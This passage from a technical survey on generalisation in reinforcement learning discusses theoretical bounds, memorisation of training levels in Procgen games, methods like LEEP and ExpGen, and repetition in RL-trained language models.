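With enough contexts, policies that tie for the best training score also have test returns within 2t of each other, so it hardly matters which one the learning algorithm finds. With few contexts, the test returns of tied policies can differ as much as those of process of elimination and endlessly repeating "coat".

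### Memory makes the list much longer

A policy with memory has to specify an action for every possible history. Even with only two possible observations at each step, the agent can face about a million histories after 20 steps. If it has two actions, there are then 2 to the power of a million ways to assign actions to those histories for that step alone. Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman (2021) applied the finite-list bound to such policies in *Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability* and found that the number of contexts the bound requires grows exponentially with the length of the task.

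They also proved that this growth is unavoidable without further assumptions. Their example has 2ᵀ problems, each with its own T-digit binary number. The states the agent passes through usually give the digits of this number, and the correct final action depends on which problem it is. If all the problems are equally likely, a sample of 2ᵀ draws misses about 37% of them. For T = 20, more than a million training contexts still leave about a 37% chance that the next problem is new. The ERM policy has no evidence about the right action in a new problem, and neither would any other method without prior knowledge of how the actions relate to the numbers, so the example demonstrates a shortage of data more than a defect of ERM.

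Hidden contexts can also limit performance however much the agent trains. Ye and colleagues describe problems that require opposite actions and that the agent can't tell apart in advance. No single policy can match the best policy for every problem, and in some cases the shortfall is at least half of the maximum return. Their guarantee for ERM therefore compares it with the policy that has the highest average return across problems. They also prove that when the agent can keep practising in the test problem, even exact knowledge of the distribution of problems reduces its long-run losses by at most a constant factor in some hard cases.

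### Assumptions that make contexts go further

To improve on the exponential bound, Tamar and colleagues add a penalty to empirical risk minimisation that pulls the agent's action probabilities towards uniform, much like an entropy bonus. Removing one training context then changes the chosen policy only slightly, which limits how closely the policy can fit any single context. If the distribution of problems has suitable structure, the resulting guarantee is much better than the one for a finite list.

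*Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks* (Rimon and Tamar, 2022) departs further from ERM. The method estimates the distribution of tasks from the training sample, smooths it, and trains the agent on tasks drawn from the estimate. Its guarantee depends on the dimension of the task distribution, which helps if the tasks vary in only a few ways, even if each task has many states.

Other guarantees assume that similar contexts give similar returns. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a policy that is within ε of optimal in every training task. Its shortfall in a new task is at most

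$$\varepsilon+2L\,d$$

where d is the distance to the nearest training task and L limits how fast any policy's return can change with distance. Longer training or a larger model can reduce only ε. To reduce d, the developer needs more training tasks, or better placed ones. The assumption is plausible for a robot whose friction varies slightly. It is much less plausible for a maze, where moving one wall can turn a perfect route into a failure.

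*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar assumption to prove a guarantee for ERM itself. The contexts are prostate cancer patients whose tumours develop differently, and the agent decides each month whether to give a drug. If each patient is described by d > 2 parameters, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of patients. With the four parameters used here, halving the error takes about 16 times as many patients. Without the assumption, the number of patients required grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

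The clinical trial of the existing treatment schedule had only 17 patients, but a simulator can generate as many as the developer wants. In simulation, the learned policy raised the average time before the disease progressed from 29.6 months under the existing schedule to 50.4 months. On 32 simulated patients fitted to clinical data, policies trained on a broad artificial population did about as well as policies trained on a population matched to those patients. Generating more training contexts this way helps only as far as the simulator represents real patients.

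A single training context can be useful when enough is known about the dynamics. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, assume that the agent observes the context and that the effects of small context changes on transitions and rewards are known. They adjust each recorded step to approximate what would have happened in a nearby context, then train on both the recorded and adjusted steps. For a given policy, the error in the estimated values grows at most with the square of the distance from the training context.

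However, the proof requires heavy discounting. If a small change in the state carries over in full to the next state, and the policy's actions change as fast as the state does, γ must be below ½, while agents are commonly trained with 0.99. The test contexts also differ from the training context by design, so the result concerns distribution shift.

*Minimax PAC Bounds for Learning in Exogenous Contextual MDPs* (Pla, Richard and colleagues, 2026) gives guarantees that don't depend on the number of possible contexts. The context in these problems changes at every step, like the next piece in Tetris. In the simplest case, the agent already knows what each action does in every context, as if the zookeeper could read any map. Otherwise, the method draws fresh samples from a simulator of the current context before acting, and a robot in an unfamiliar zoo has no such simulator.

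### A shared solution can be hard to find

Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, constructed families of problems that look ideal for generalisation. All the problems in a family have the same transitions and similar rewards, and each is easy to solve alone. One policy is optimal from the starting state in all of them, as the principle of unchanged optimality requires. Yet finding a policy whose average return is within ¼ of the best linear policy's can take a number of queries of the order of

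$$\min\{A^{H},\,2^{d}\}$$

for A actions, H steps and d features describing each state and action. A query means trying one action in one state of one problem. With two actions, 30 steps and at least 30 features, this is about a billion.

The proof arranges the possible action sequences as a tree and hides the shared policy among its branches. An algorithm can quickly find an optimal policy for any one problem, but this doesn't help it find the policy that works in all of them. The proof places no limit on how many problems the algorithm can draw, so the difficulty lies in searching for the shared policy. The finite-list guarantee still holds, but it assumes that the developer can find the policy with the highest training average.

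Malik and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm for problems that share deterministic transitions and a policy that is close to optimal from *every* state. It fixes one action at a time, choosing the one with the best average value over a fresh sample of problems. For 30 steps, two actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, their formula gives about 700,000 problems per step. This number is large, but it grows only polynomially with the length of the task.

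### How reusing levels changes the game

Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that play the same levels repeatedly. They treat a training level as an *instance* in which every chance event is settled in advance, so the same sequence of actions always leads to the same states, observations and rewards. In the game as a whole, what happens next depends on the current state, the agent's action and chance. In a finite set of training levels, it also depends on which level the agent is in, which the agent can infer from its history. If only one training level has two enemies before the first platform, an agent that has just met two enemies there can know everything that follows.

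For a policy fixed in advance, this does no harm on average. The paper's first two lemmas show that the transitions and the policy's value are correct when averaged over random draws of the training levels. This result doesn't carry over to a trained policy, because training adapts the policy to one particular draw.

Lemma 3 compares two kinds of policy. The first acts on the agent's best estimate of which training level it is in and where it is in that level. The second acts only on an estimate of the current state, as a player new to the level would have to. On the training levels, the best policy of the first kind scores at least as high as the best of the second. In the game as a whole, the best policy of the second kind scores at least as high as the policy that was best in training. A policy that generalises can therefore be suboptimal on the training set. Both inequalities allow a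 tie, so an example is needed to show that the scores can differ.

The paper's example is a set of slot machines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one of ten machines pays out 60% of the time and the other nine pay out 30% of the time. Always playing the best machine wins 60% of plays. In a single training level the outcomes are fixed, and at any point there is a 98% chance that at least one machine is about to pay. An agent that has memorised the level picks a machine that is about to pay whenever there is one, so it wins 98% of its plays. The same choices in a new level win about 36% of plays.

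Adding training levels solves this problem only slowly if the agent has a memory, because each win or loss at best halves, on average, the number of levels the agent might be in. The agent needs about ten plays to recognise which of 1,000 levels it is in, and doubling the number of levels adds only about one play. Once it recognises the level, it can exploit what it has memorised for the rest of the episode.

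Bertran and colleagues compare such behaviour to *speed-running*, in which people race through a video game they know by heart. They test on CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps through a scrolling level to reach a coin at the end. An agent that has memorised where a level's hazards are can take a running jump and land safely, but the same jump may be fatal in a new level.

Unlike the zookeeper example, CoinRun has hidden information. The agent can't see hazards that haven't yet scrolled into view, so even a player who understood the game perfectly would need to be careful in a new level. CoinRun agents may also misread what is on the screen, as the zookeeper misreads maps, so either problem can lower the test score.

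### Checking the information bound

Lemma 4 in the same paper relates the generalisation gap to how much the learned policy depends on the training levels:

$$\mathbb E\,|V^{I}_\pi-V_\pi|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2C^2\,\mathrm{MI}}{n}}$$

Here Vᴵ is the policy's value on the n training levels, V is its value in the whole game, and values lie in a range of width C. MI is the mutual information between the levels and the policy, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. It is zero if the policy does not depend on the levels.

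The lemma cites a theorem by Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, but doesn't quite follow from it. The theorem limits the *average gap*, in which positive and negative gaps can cancel, while the lemma concerns the *average size of the gap*. For that quantity, Xu and Raginsky prove a separate theorem with an extra term:

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^2\,(\mathrm{MI}+\ln 2)}{2n}}$$

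The extra term matters when MI is zero. A policy chosen without looking at the levels will still score a little above or below its true value on any sample, by luck, but Lemma 4 puts the expected size of the gap at zero, so the lemma as written is false in that case. However, its constant is twice as large as necessary, which makes up for the missing term once MI reaches a third of a bit. Any policy that has adapted noticeably to its levels should exceed that.

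The information bound agrees with the finite-list bound where both apply. A choice among K policies can carry at most ln K nats of information. Xu and Raginsky note that, for ERM, the bound on the average gap also limits the average shortfall from the best policy. For a million policies and 200 contexts, that limit is 0.19C, compared with the 0.42C limit that holds with 95% probability.

The bound is of little use for calculating the exact size of a neural network's generalisation gap. According to *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024), the mutual information is infinite when a deterministic learner turns continuous data into continuous parameters. In practice, the bound means that a developer can reduce what the policy learns about individual contexts instead of adding more contexts. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) applies this to imitation learning,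 where an agent copies demonstrations, by hiding some information about the task from the demonstrator. One term of its error bound shrinks when there are more demonstrated tasks, and also when the demonstrations contain less information about the task.

### The CoinRun test

Bertran and colleagues trained agents on 500 CoinRun levels for 256 million frames and tested them on new levels. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin, so a score of 9.74 means the agent reached it 97.4% of the time. The baseline agent had a recurrent memory. Two others added a penalty on large network weights, and one of these also trained with parts of the image blanked out.

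In their own method, the researchers divided the levels among ten policies that shared one memory network. Each policy learned from its own group of levels, but the agent chose its actions from the average of all ten policies, in both training and testing. A reckless jump that works in only one group therefore gets little weight in the average. LEEP, which Ghosh and colleagues tried on 50 maze levels among other tests, uses a similar idea.

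| Agent | Training score | Test score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 500 levels | 9.74 | 7.47 | 2.27 |
| With weight penalty | 9.56 | 7.49 | 2.07 |
| With weight penalty and blanked-out patches | 9.36 | 7.99 | 1.37 |
| Ensemble of ten policies | 9.54 | 8.23 | 1.31 |
| Trained on unlimited levels | 9.14 | 9.05 | 0.09 |

The agent trained on unlimited levels did worst on the 500 training levels and best on new ones, which is consistent with Lemma 3. It had far more contexts to learn from, so its advantage over the baseline isn't evidence against ERM. The ensemble is a fairer comparison because it used the same 500 levels as the baseline. It scored 0.20 points lower than the baseline in training and 0.76 points higher in testing.

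Part of that gain may not come from sacrificing training return. The ensemble and the agent with only a weight penalty had almost the same training score, yet the ensemble scored 0.74 higher on new levels. Its lead over the agent trained with blanked-out patches was smaller, at 0.24, and the two scores' reported margins overlap.

A more direct test for speed-running compared how long the agents took on levels where they reached the coin. On training levels, where episodes lasted about 45 to 50 frames, the agent with unlimited levels took on average 4.65 frames longer than the baseline, and the ensemble took 2.73 frames longer. On new levels, the differences were 1.51 and 1.14 frames. The baseline's lead was therefore larger on levels where it could rely on memory, although the differences varied widely from level to level.

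Generalisation seems to depend on which policy chooses the actions during training. In another version of the ensemble, each policy played its own group of levels, so it could practise shortcuts that worked only there. This version did worse on new levels. The 2020 experiments cover a single game, so they are better evidence that the effect exists than of its typical size.

### Test scores with few and many contexts

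More recently, Usaratniwart and colleagues varied two physical properties of simulated robots, such as mass and friction, between 0.1 and 3 times their normal values. They trained one agent only at the normal values and another on 26 environments, 25 of them random. A third agent also trained only at the normal values, but with a reward function adjusted to raise its scores in the 25 random environments. They then tested all three agents in the same 100 new environments.

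| Task | Trained on 1 environment | Trained on 26 | Trained on 1, with scores from 25 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 527 | 907 | 927 |
| Hopper | 622 | 1,260 | 1,674 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,563 | 4,956 | 3,992 |
| Ant | 2,155 | 2,741 | 2,566 |

Training on 26 environments instead of one raised test return on all four tasks, by 27% to 103%. The single environment was the standard one rather than a random draw, so part of the improvement comes from removing a distribution shift. Training on all 26 is ordinary ERM. The third method, which searches for a good reward function, beat ERM on two tasks and lost on the other two. Its search could use up to 490 million training steps, about ten times as many as ERM had. It also kept the policies that scored best in the 25 other environments, which may explain some of its success.

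A better rule may also help less when there are more training contexts. In the offline maze experiments, APE-V outperformed an agent without an ensemble by a smaller margin after training on 1,000 mazes than after training on 200.

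## Experiments on procedurally generated games, and rival explanations of their results

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 games that includes CoinRun. For each level, a program sets the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects appear. The agent receives a 64 by 64 pixel image and picks one of 15 actions. The designers minimised the need for memory, and expected success to depend mainly on recognising the important objects and reacting to them.

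In the standard protocol, the agent trains on 200 levels of the easy version of the games. In the hard version, it trains on 500 levels for 200 million steps. Both versions test the agent on the full distribution of levels. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a NeurIPS competition that used Procgen to compare how well methods generalise.

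Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents strongly overfitted the small sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the generalisation gap. In many games the *training* score also rose once the set passed a certain size. The researchers attribute this to an implicit curriculum, in which practice on some levels helps with others.

That rise shows that the agents trained on fewer levels did not reach the best possible training score. On average, that best score can only fall or stay the same as levels are added, because one policy has to suit them all. So Procgen agents only approximate ERM, and a poor test score may be partly due to poor training.

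### A linked ensemble

Ghosh and colleagues used Procgen to test LEEP, short for Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw four samples from the 200 training levels, with replacement. If each sample has 200 draws, it contains about 127 different levels.
2. Train one policy on each sample with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps.
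3. Combine the policies by taking, for each action, the largest probability that any of them gives it. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
4. Throughout training, penalise each policy for departing from the combined policy in the states it visits. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two policies give every action the same probability.

At test time, the combined policy plays the game.

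Suppose that at a fork three policies go left with probability 90% and the fourth goes right with probability 90%. The highest probability for each direction is 90%, so the combined policy is equally likely to go left or right, whereas averaging the four would send the agent left 70% of the time. Ghosh and colleagues chose the maximum so that the agent would not rule out an action that even one policy might take. The combined policy still can't take an action that every policy has dropped, which might happen to peeking if all four policies followed the map.

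The penalty also discourages memorised routes. Suppose only the fourth policy has trained on the level with the fork. It may have memorised that the exit is on the right, while the others have to choose a direction from the image. It can reduce its penalty by acting more like the others. This works less well for the roughly 16% of levels that appear in all four samples, since every policy can memorise those.

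### The bound behind LEEP

Two propositions motivate the design, and both treat the four samples as equally likely environments. According to Proposition 6.1, the combined policy's average return is at least the average return of the four policies, each in its own environment, minus a term that grows as those policies differ more from the combined policy. So if the four policies each do well in their own environment and behave alike, the combined policy must do well too.

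Proposition 6.2 is the guarantee mentioned earlier, that joint training with a heavy enough penalty gives the best memoryless policy for the sampled environments. It holds because setting all four policies to that best policy makes the penalty zero, so the joint optimum can't be worse.

Each of LEEP's four environments is a collection of training levels, so a policy's average return over the environments is a weighted average of its returns on those levels. The policy that Proposition 6.2 identifies as best maximises this weighted average, so solving the problem exactly would be a version of ERM. The proposition therefore can't explain why LEEP would do better on new levels. Any such improvement must come from how the penalty affects imperfect training, or from which of several equally good policies the networks end up learning.

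### Results and ablations

Ghosh and colleagues compared LEEP with PPO on the easy versions of four games, with five random seeds for each. LEEP had a higher test return on Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. The two tied on BigFish, where LEEP's results varied less between seeds. LEEP's training return was at least as high as PPO's in all four games. So, unlike the zookeeper who always peeks, LEEP did not give up training return to do better on new levels.

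With only 50 training mazes, PPO's test return fell as training went on and ended below that of its initial random policy. LEEP avoided this decline. An agent that had learned nothing useful about new mazes should do about as well as a random one. PPO did worse, so it must have acted with some confidence on wrong inferences about the mazes, perhaps going in circles where random moves would eventually have freed it. The scores alone don't show how often this happened.

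The researchers then tested modified versions of LEEP on Maze and Heist. An ensemble without the penalty beat PPO but did worse than LEEP, so having several networks accounts for only part of the gain. Averaging the policies instead of taking the maximum also lowered test performance. Distral, an earlier method that trains linked policies to solve a given set of tasks, sped up learning on the training levels but did not bring the same improvement on new ones.

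This evidence is narrow. Ghosh and colleagues picked the four games because earlier work found large generalisation gaps in them, and they tuned the strength of the penalty on Maze. Hardware limits kept the ensemble to four policies. All the policies were memoryless, so the experiments don't test whether an agent can learn from its mistakes within an episode. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, 2025) found that memory helped simulated robots cope with hidden changes in their dynamics, but those robots learned from fixed datasets and faced a shift between training and test.

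*Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) later compared LEEP with PPO on all 16 games, using 25 million training steps. LEEP had a higher average test score than PPO on Maze, Heist and BigFish, and a lower one on the other 13 games. In some games LEEP barely learned to play. Its *training* score was 5.3 on StarPilot, compared with PPO's 29.0, and 0.3 on BossFight, compared with PPO's 8.0. A penalty tuned on Maze may have been too strong for those games.

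With 50 million steps on ten of the games, LEEP led on Jumper and the four games that Ghosh and colleagues had chosen, and trailed on the other five. Zisselman and colleagues used published scores where they couldn't reproduce them, so this is not a fully independent replication.

### Exploring when the ensemble disagrees

Zisselman and colleagues shared the aim of acting well under uncertainty, but argued that random moves are a poor way to explore a new level. Their method, ExpGen, trains a separate policy to explore. Instead of receiving the game's reward, this policy is rewarded more the further the current screen is from similar screens earlier in the episode. Its memory helps it avoid places it has already visited. In Maze it learns to visit every reachable square except the goal, because reaching the goal would end the episode.

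The exploration policy generalises well to new mazes. In two sets of runs with 200 training mazes, its score was 1.7% and 7.7% lower on new mazes than on the training mazes, compared with 38.8% lower for a policy trained to reach the goal. Zisselman and colleagues suggest that a policy trained without the game's reward learns nothing about where the rewards are in the training levels, so it has less to overfit. They leave open whether it is also less sensitive to differences in layout.

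ExpGen also trains ten memoryless policies on the ordinary reward. At each step in a new level, the agent takes an action if enough of the ten agree on it. Otherwise it follows the exploration policy for a short, random number of steps. The number is random because a fixed one could leave the agent moving back and forth between two squares, with the ten policies sending it one way and the exploration policy sending it back.

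The method resembles the zookeeper's best strategy, which was to peek only when the map was scrawled. Disagreement is a sign that the agent may be misreading the level, so it explores instead. On Maze, where a score of 10 means reaching the goal every time, Zisselman and colleagues compared ExpGen with several alternatives trained on the same number of levels.

| Agent | Training score | Test score |
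|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9.1 | 5.6 |
| PPO with memory | 9.5 | 5.4 |
| LEEP | 9.4 | 6.6 |
| Ensemble, random action when it disagrees | 9.3 | 6.2 |
| ExpGen | 9.6 | 8.2 |

Memory alone did not help, as expected from the guessing game. The most informative comparison is between the last two rows. Both agents rely on an ensemble trained for reward, but when its members disagree, one explores properly and the other moves at random. Exploring properly raised the test score by 2.0 points.

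ExpGen also scored 7.4 on Heist, compared with 4.5 for LEEP and 2.4 for PPO. On Jumper, it scored 6.7, compared with 5.4 for LEEP and 5.8 for PPO. A single policy trained on a mixture of the game's reward and the exploration reward did better than PPO on Maze but worse than ExpGen.

The comparison with LEEP isn't entirely even, because ExpGen used more networks and its required level of agreement was set separately for each game. In five games, the requirement was one policy out of ten, which effectively turns exploration off.

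### Irrelevant detail in the picture

Some causes of the poor scores may have little to do with how an agent handles uncertainty. For example, the network may rely on irrelevant parts of the image, such as the background colour in the cross-shaped grid.

Data augmentation provides some of the best evidence for this explanation. UCB-DrAC, an augmentation method, alters the training images and teaches the agent to respond to the altered versions in the same way. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) reports average scores over all 16 games, with PPO's scores set to 100. UCB-DrAC scored 119 in training and 140 on new levels. The gain was larger on new levels, as one would expect if augmentation removed misleading associations. Cobbe and colleagues also found that larger networks generalised better, with no change to the objective.

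Not all of these methods work. Rand-FM, which passes the images through a randomly initialised network layer, scored 88 in training and 78 on new levels. How much augmentation helps also depends on the game. In the comparison by Zisselman and colleagues, UCB-DrAC raised the test score from PPO's 2.9 to 9.2 on BigFish, but only from 5.6 to 6.3 on Maze.

Zisselman and colleagues tested the visual explanation with a maze in which the agent saw only its own position, not the walls or the goal. The colours never changed, so there was almost no irrelevant visual detail to overfit to. An agent with memory solved 85% of its 128 training mazes but did no better than a random policy on new ones. It had learned to recognise each training maze from the results of its moves and then follow a memorised route. Removing visual detail is therefore not enough to prevent overfitting. However, this problem differs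 from the ordinary Maze game, where the agent can see the whole layout.

The visual explanation is compatible with Ghosh and colleagues' argument. In the zookeeper example, a robot with better perception would read more new maps correctly, which would raise q, but the choice between following the map and peeking would still matter for the maps it misreads.

### Value estimates that memorise levels

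Raileanu and Fergus identified a different source of overfitting. PPO agents usually use one network to output both the policy and an estimate of the *value* of the current state, meaning the return the agent can expect from there. Training uses the value estimate to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. But estimating the value can require information that the policy doesn't need.

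Their example comes from Ninja, a game in which the agent sees only part of the level and the goal is always to the right. Two levels begin with equivalent scenes but different backgrounds. A PPO agent finishes one in 24 steps and the other in 50. With γ = 0.999, the reward of 10 for finishing is worth 9.76 at the start of the shorter level and 9.51 at the start of the longer one. The best first action is the same in both levels. But the network has to distinguish them to predict the two values, for instance by associating a black background with a short level. Since the policy uses the same internal features, it may come to depend on the background too.

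Giving the policy its own network doesn't solve the problem, because the policy's training signal is sparse and noisy, and learning to predict values helps a network find useful features. Raileanu and Fergus's method, DAAC, therefore has a separate policy network predict the *advantage* of each action, which is how much better it is than the agent's usual behaviour. The advantage depends less than the value does on how much of the level remains. A second version, IDAAC, also trains the policy network so that its features can't be used to tell which of two screens came first in an episode.

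Averaged over the 16 games, with PPO's score again set to 100, DAAC scored 131 in training and 162 on new levels, and IDAAC scored 132 and 164. In tests on four games, DAAC beat a version whose policy network still predicted values, and another that predicted advantages but kept a single shared network. These comparisons are the best evidence for the explanation, because they show that both changes matter.

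Raileanu and Fergus also trained PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels, and found that agents with higher test scores had *less* accurate value estimates. This fits their account but is weaker evidence, because training on more levels both makes values harder to memorise and directly improves generalisation. The number of levels could therefore produce the correlation even if memorised values did no harm.

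IDAAC scored 5.6 on new mazes, the same as PPO. That makes sense if the problem comes from parts of a level being off the screen. In Maze, the agent can in principle work out its distance from the goal from the image, so it doesn't need to recognise the level to predict the value.

### Too few states visited in training

Jiang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how agents collect experience, which can leave them unprepared for the states they enter after a mistake in a new level. In a simplified version of BigFish, for example, an agent that has tried two routes in training can use the second when the first is unsafe in a new level.

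A method called EDE trains several networks to predict the distribution of returns from each action. If their predictions for an action differ, more experience should help, so the agent explores that action. If the predictions are similar but all show highly variable returns, the variation may come from chance or from the agent not knowing which level it is in, and further exploration would be less useful. Several copies of the agent collect experience at once with different amounts of exploration, which keeps the data varied after the agent has learned a good policy.

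EDE's median test score on Procgen was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the algorithm it builds on. Using either the uncertainty estimates or the varied exploration alone gave a smaller improvement. Exploring where total uncertainty was high, including the part due to chance, did much worse than exploring based only on how much the networks disagreed.

These results don't show how much of the gain comes from reduced overfitting, since better exploration can also help an agent learn its training levels. Using EDE's approach to exploration in the Rainbow algorithm raised its score on the game Crafter from 4.3% to 11.7%. Crafter has a practically unlimited supply of training levels, so reduced overfitting to a small set of levels can't explain that improvement.

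Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, ran a test that comes closer to isolating the effect. A DQN agent had to reach a goal in a grid of four connected rooms, where the doorways, the goal and the starting position varied. Adding some random moves to the agent's stored experience barely changed its training performance but slightly improved its performance in new layouts. The agent had learned about states that did not affect its training return but helped it generalise.

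The random moves also made the agent's value estimates less accurate. Weltevrede and colleagues argue that a network can learn new false associations from inaccurate values, which would offset some of the benefit of seeing more states. Explore-Go, the method they also used in the cross-shaped grid, confines pure exploration to the start of each training episode. This gave the agent both varied states and accurate values, and the agent generalised considerably better. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment doesn't fully separate the two effects.

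### Telling the explanations apart

Comparing test scores across games helps show where each explanation applies. The scores below come from Zisselman and colleagues, who also combined ExpGen with IDAAC. The last row is the average over all 16 games, after rescaling each game's score with the paper's constants so that 0 is roughly the score of trivial play and 1 is close to the maximum.

| Game | PPO | LEEP | IDAAC | ExpGen | ExpGen with IDAAC |
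|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Jumper | 5.8 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| BigFish | 2.9 | 4.9 | 18.5 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| Plunder | 7.8 | 4.4 | 23.3 | 5.5 | 23.6 |
| Dodgeball | 2.2 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Rescaled average, all 16 games | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

IDAAC helps a lot in BigFish and Plunder but hardly at all in Maze. Adding exploration to IDAAC raises the rescaled average from 0.50 to 0.58, and Maze and Heist together account for about four fifths of that increase. So no single explanation fits all the games. In Maze and Heist, one wrong belief about the route can keep the agent from the goal, and exploring gives it another chance. In BigFish and Plunder, learning better features from the training levels matters far more than exploring at test time.

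The clearest evidence that test-time behaviour matters comes from comparing exploration with random movement when the members of an ensemble disagree. The reward-seeking policies are trained the same way in both cases, so differences in perception, value estimates or the states those policies visited in training can't explain the gain. The image-guessing experiment allowed the same kind of comparison.

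LEEP's results are harder to interpret because its penalty affects both what the networks learn and how the agent behaves when uncertain. A higher score could therefore reflect better perception, less memorisation or more useful randomness. The results for UCB-DrAC, IDAAC and EDE are similarly limited. They show that an agent can generalise better while still training to maximise the usual reward, but not that it has reached the best test return possible from its training levels.

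A further question is whether the *objective* is at fault, meaning that the best policy for new levels must do worse in training. Two agents in Maze fit this pattern. ExpGen with IDAAC scored 7.4 in training and 7.8 on new levels, while PPO scored 9.1 and 5.6, so choosing between them by training score would select the one that does worse on new levels. But ExpGen built on PPO beat both agents on both measures, scoring 9.6 in training and 8.3 on new levels, so generalising well in Maze did not require a lower training return.

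PPO was also far from optimal in training on some games. On Heist it scored 6.1 in training, while ExpGen scored 9.4. ERM can't fully explain PPO's low test score there, because a policy with a much higher training return existed and PPO didn't find it.

Averages over all 16 games give a little more support to the idea that training return is a poor guide to generalisation. PPG, another algorithm in the comparison by Raileanu and Fergus, had the highest training score, at 145, but scored 152 on new levels, compared with IDAAC's 164. However, PPG and IDAAC are different learning algorithms, and neither finds the exact ERM policy. Their scores show that a higher training score doesn't guarantee a higher test score, but not that the best policy must sacrifice training return.

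Weltevrede and colleagues' experiment with random moves suggests instead that, as in the cross-shaped grid, different policies earn nearly the same training return, so a developer could choose between them without sacrificing training return.

Usaratniwart and colleagues changed the objective itself by training simulated robots on an adjusted reward. Their search also kept the best of many policies, and they point out that they would have to repeat it with the unchanged reward to tell how much of the gain came from each.

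A more decisive Procgen experiment would first train agents until they solved nearly every training level, then give them a fallback that lowers their return on levels they already know. If agents that used the fallback did worse in training but better on new levels, and no agent with a near-perfect training score could match them on new levels, that would be strong evidence that empirical risk minimisation can be suboptimal for generalisation. The experiments described here don't meet those conditions.

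In Zisselman and colleagues' 2023 comparison, ExpGen with IDAAC had the best overall results on Procgen's easy setting with 200 levels. The scores still left plenty of room for improvement, especially on Dodgeball, where the maximum is about 19 and no method in the 16-game comparison scored above 4.2. Zisselman and colleagues wondered whether combining exploration with other ways of ignoring irrelevant detail would help there, or whether Dodgeball is a different kind of problem. Some later work on the same question uses other tasks. Weltevrede and colleagues tested Explore-Go on grid worlds, simulated robots and a first-person 3D game, and Usaratniwart and colleagues' 2026 experiments used simulated robots.

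## Evidence from language models trained by reinforcement learning

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models to reason. The training set is a fixed collection of questions with checkable answers, often mathematics problems. The model writes an answer one token at a time, and a program compares the final result with the recorded one. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Each question is a context, each token is an action, and the state is the question plus everything written so far. The training return is the model's average accuracy on the training set, so ERM selects the policy with the highest training accuracy.

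GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm for this, has the model answer each question several times. It then compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

If two of five answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of 1.22 and each wrong one gets −0.82. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all five are right, each gets an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing more from questions it always answers correctly.

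A language model reads the whole conversation before it chooses each token, so it has the memory that many of the Procgen agents lacked. When a user tells it that an answer is wrong, it could rule that answer out and try another, but training on single answers gives it no practice at doing this.

### The same wrong answer five times

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer maths questions in one attempt. They then gave it five attempts at each question, telling it only that its last answer was wrong. In about 70% of the cases where all five attempts failed, the model gave the same answer every time. In one example, it made a mistake in its first derivation and repeated the derivation identically in the next four turns.

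The researchers also compared publicly available models with versions that other groups had trained further with reinforcement learning. The share of distinct answers across turns fell for every model, though by very different amounts.

| Training algorithm | Model size (parameters) | Distinct answers before | Distinct answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 32 billion | 78.0% | 65.7% |
| PPO | 7 billion | 57.6% | 51.7% |
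| Dr. GRPO | 1.5 billion | 38.0% | 15.4% |
| GRPO | 0.5 billion | 34.0% | 24.3% |

Liu, Wang and colleagues explain the repetition by how reward training concentrates probability on a few answers. Suppose the model ignores the feedback and draws every answer from the same distribution q. Two answers then agree with probability

$$\sum_y q(y)^2\ \ge\ e^{-H(q)}$$

where H is the entropy, so a model with low entropy is bound to repeat itself often. A model that gives its favourite answer 93% of the time will give it five times in a row about 70% of the time. High confidence and inattention to feedback are therefore enough to produce the observed figure.

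The 70% figure probably overstates how often the model gets stuck after a first mistake, because it excludes attempts that eventually succeed. A model that repeats a wrong answer always fails and is counted, while one that changes its answer sometimes succeeds and is not. A model that gives fewer distinct answers can also still succeed more often. Single-attempt training raised the 3-billion-parameter model's success rate with five attempts from 52.3% to 79.7% on held-out questions of the type used in training.

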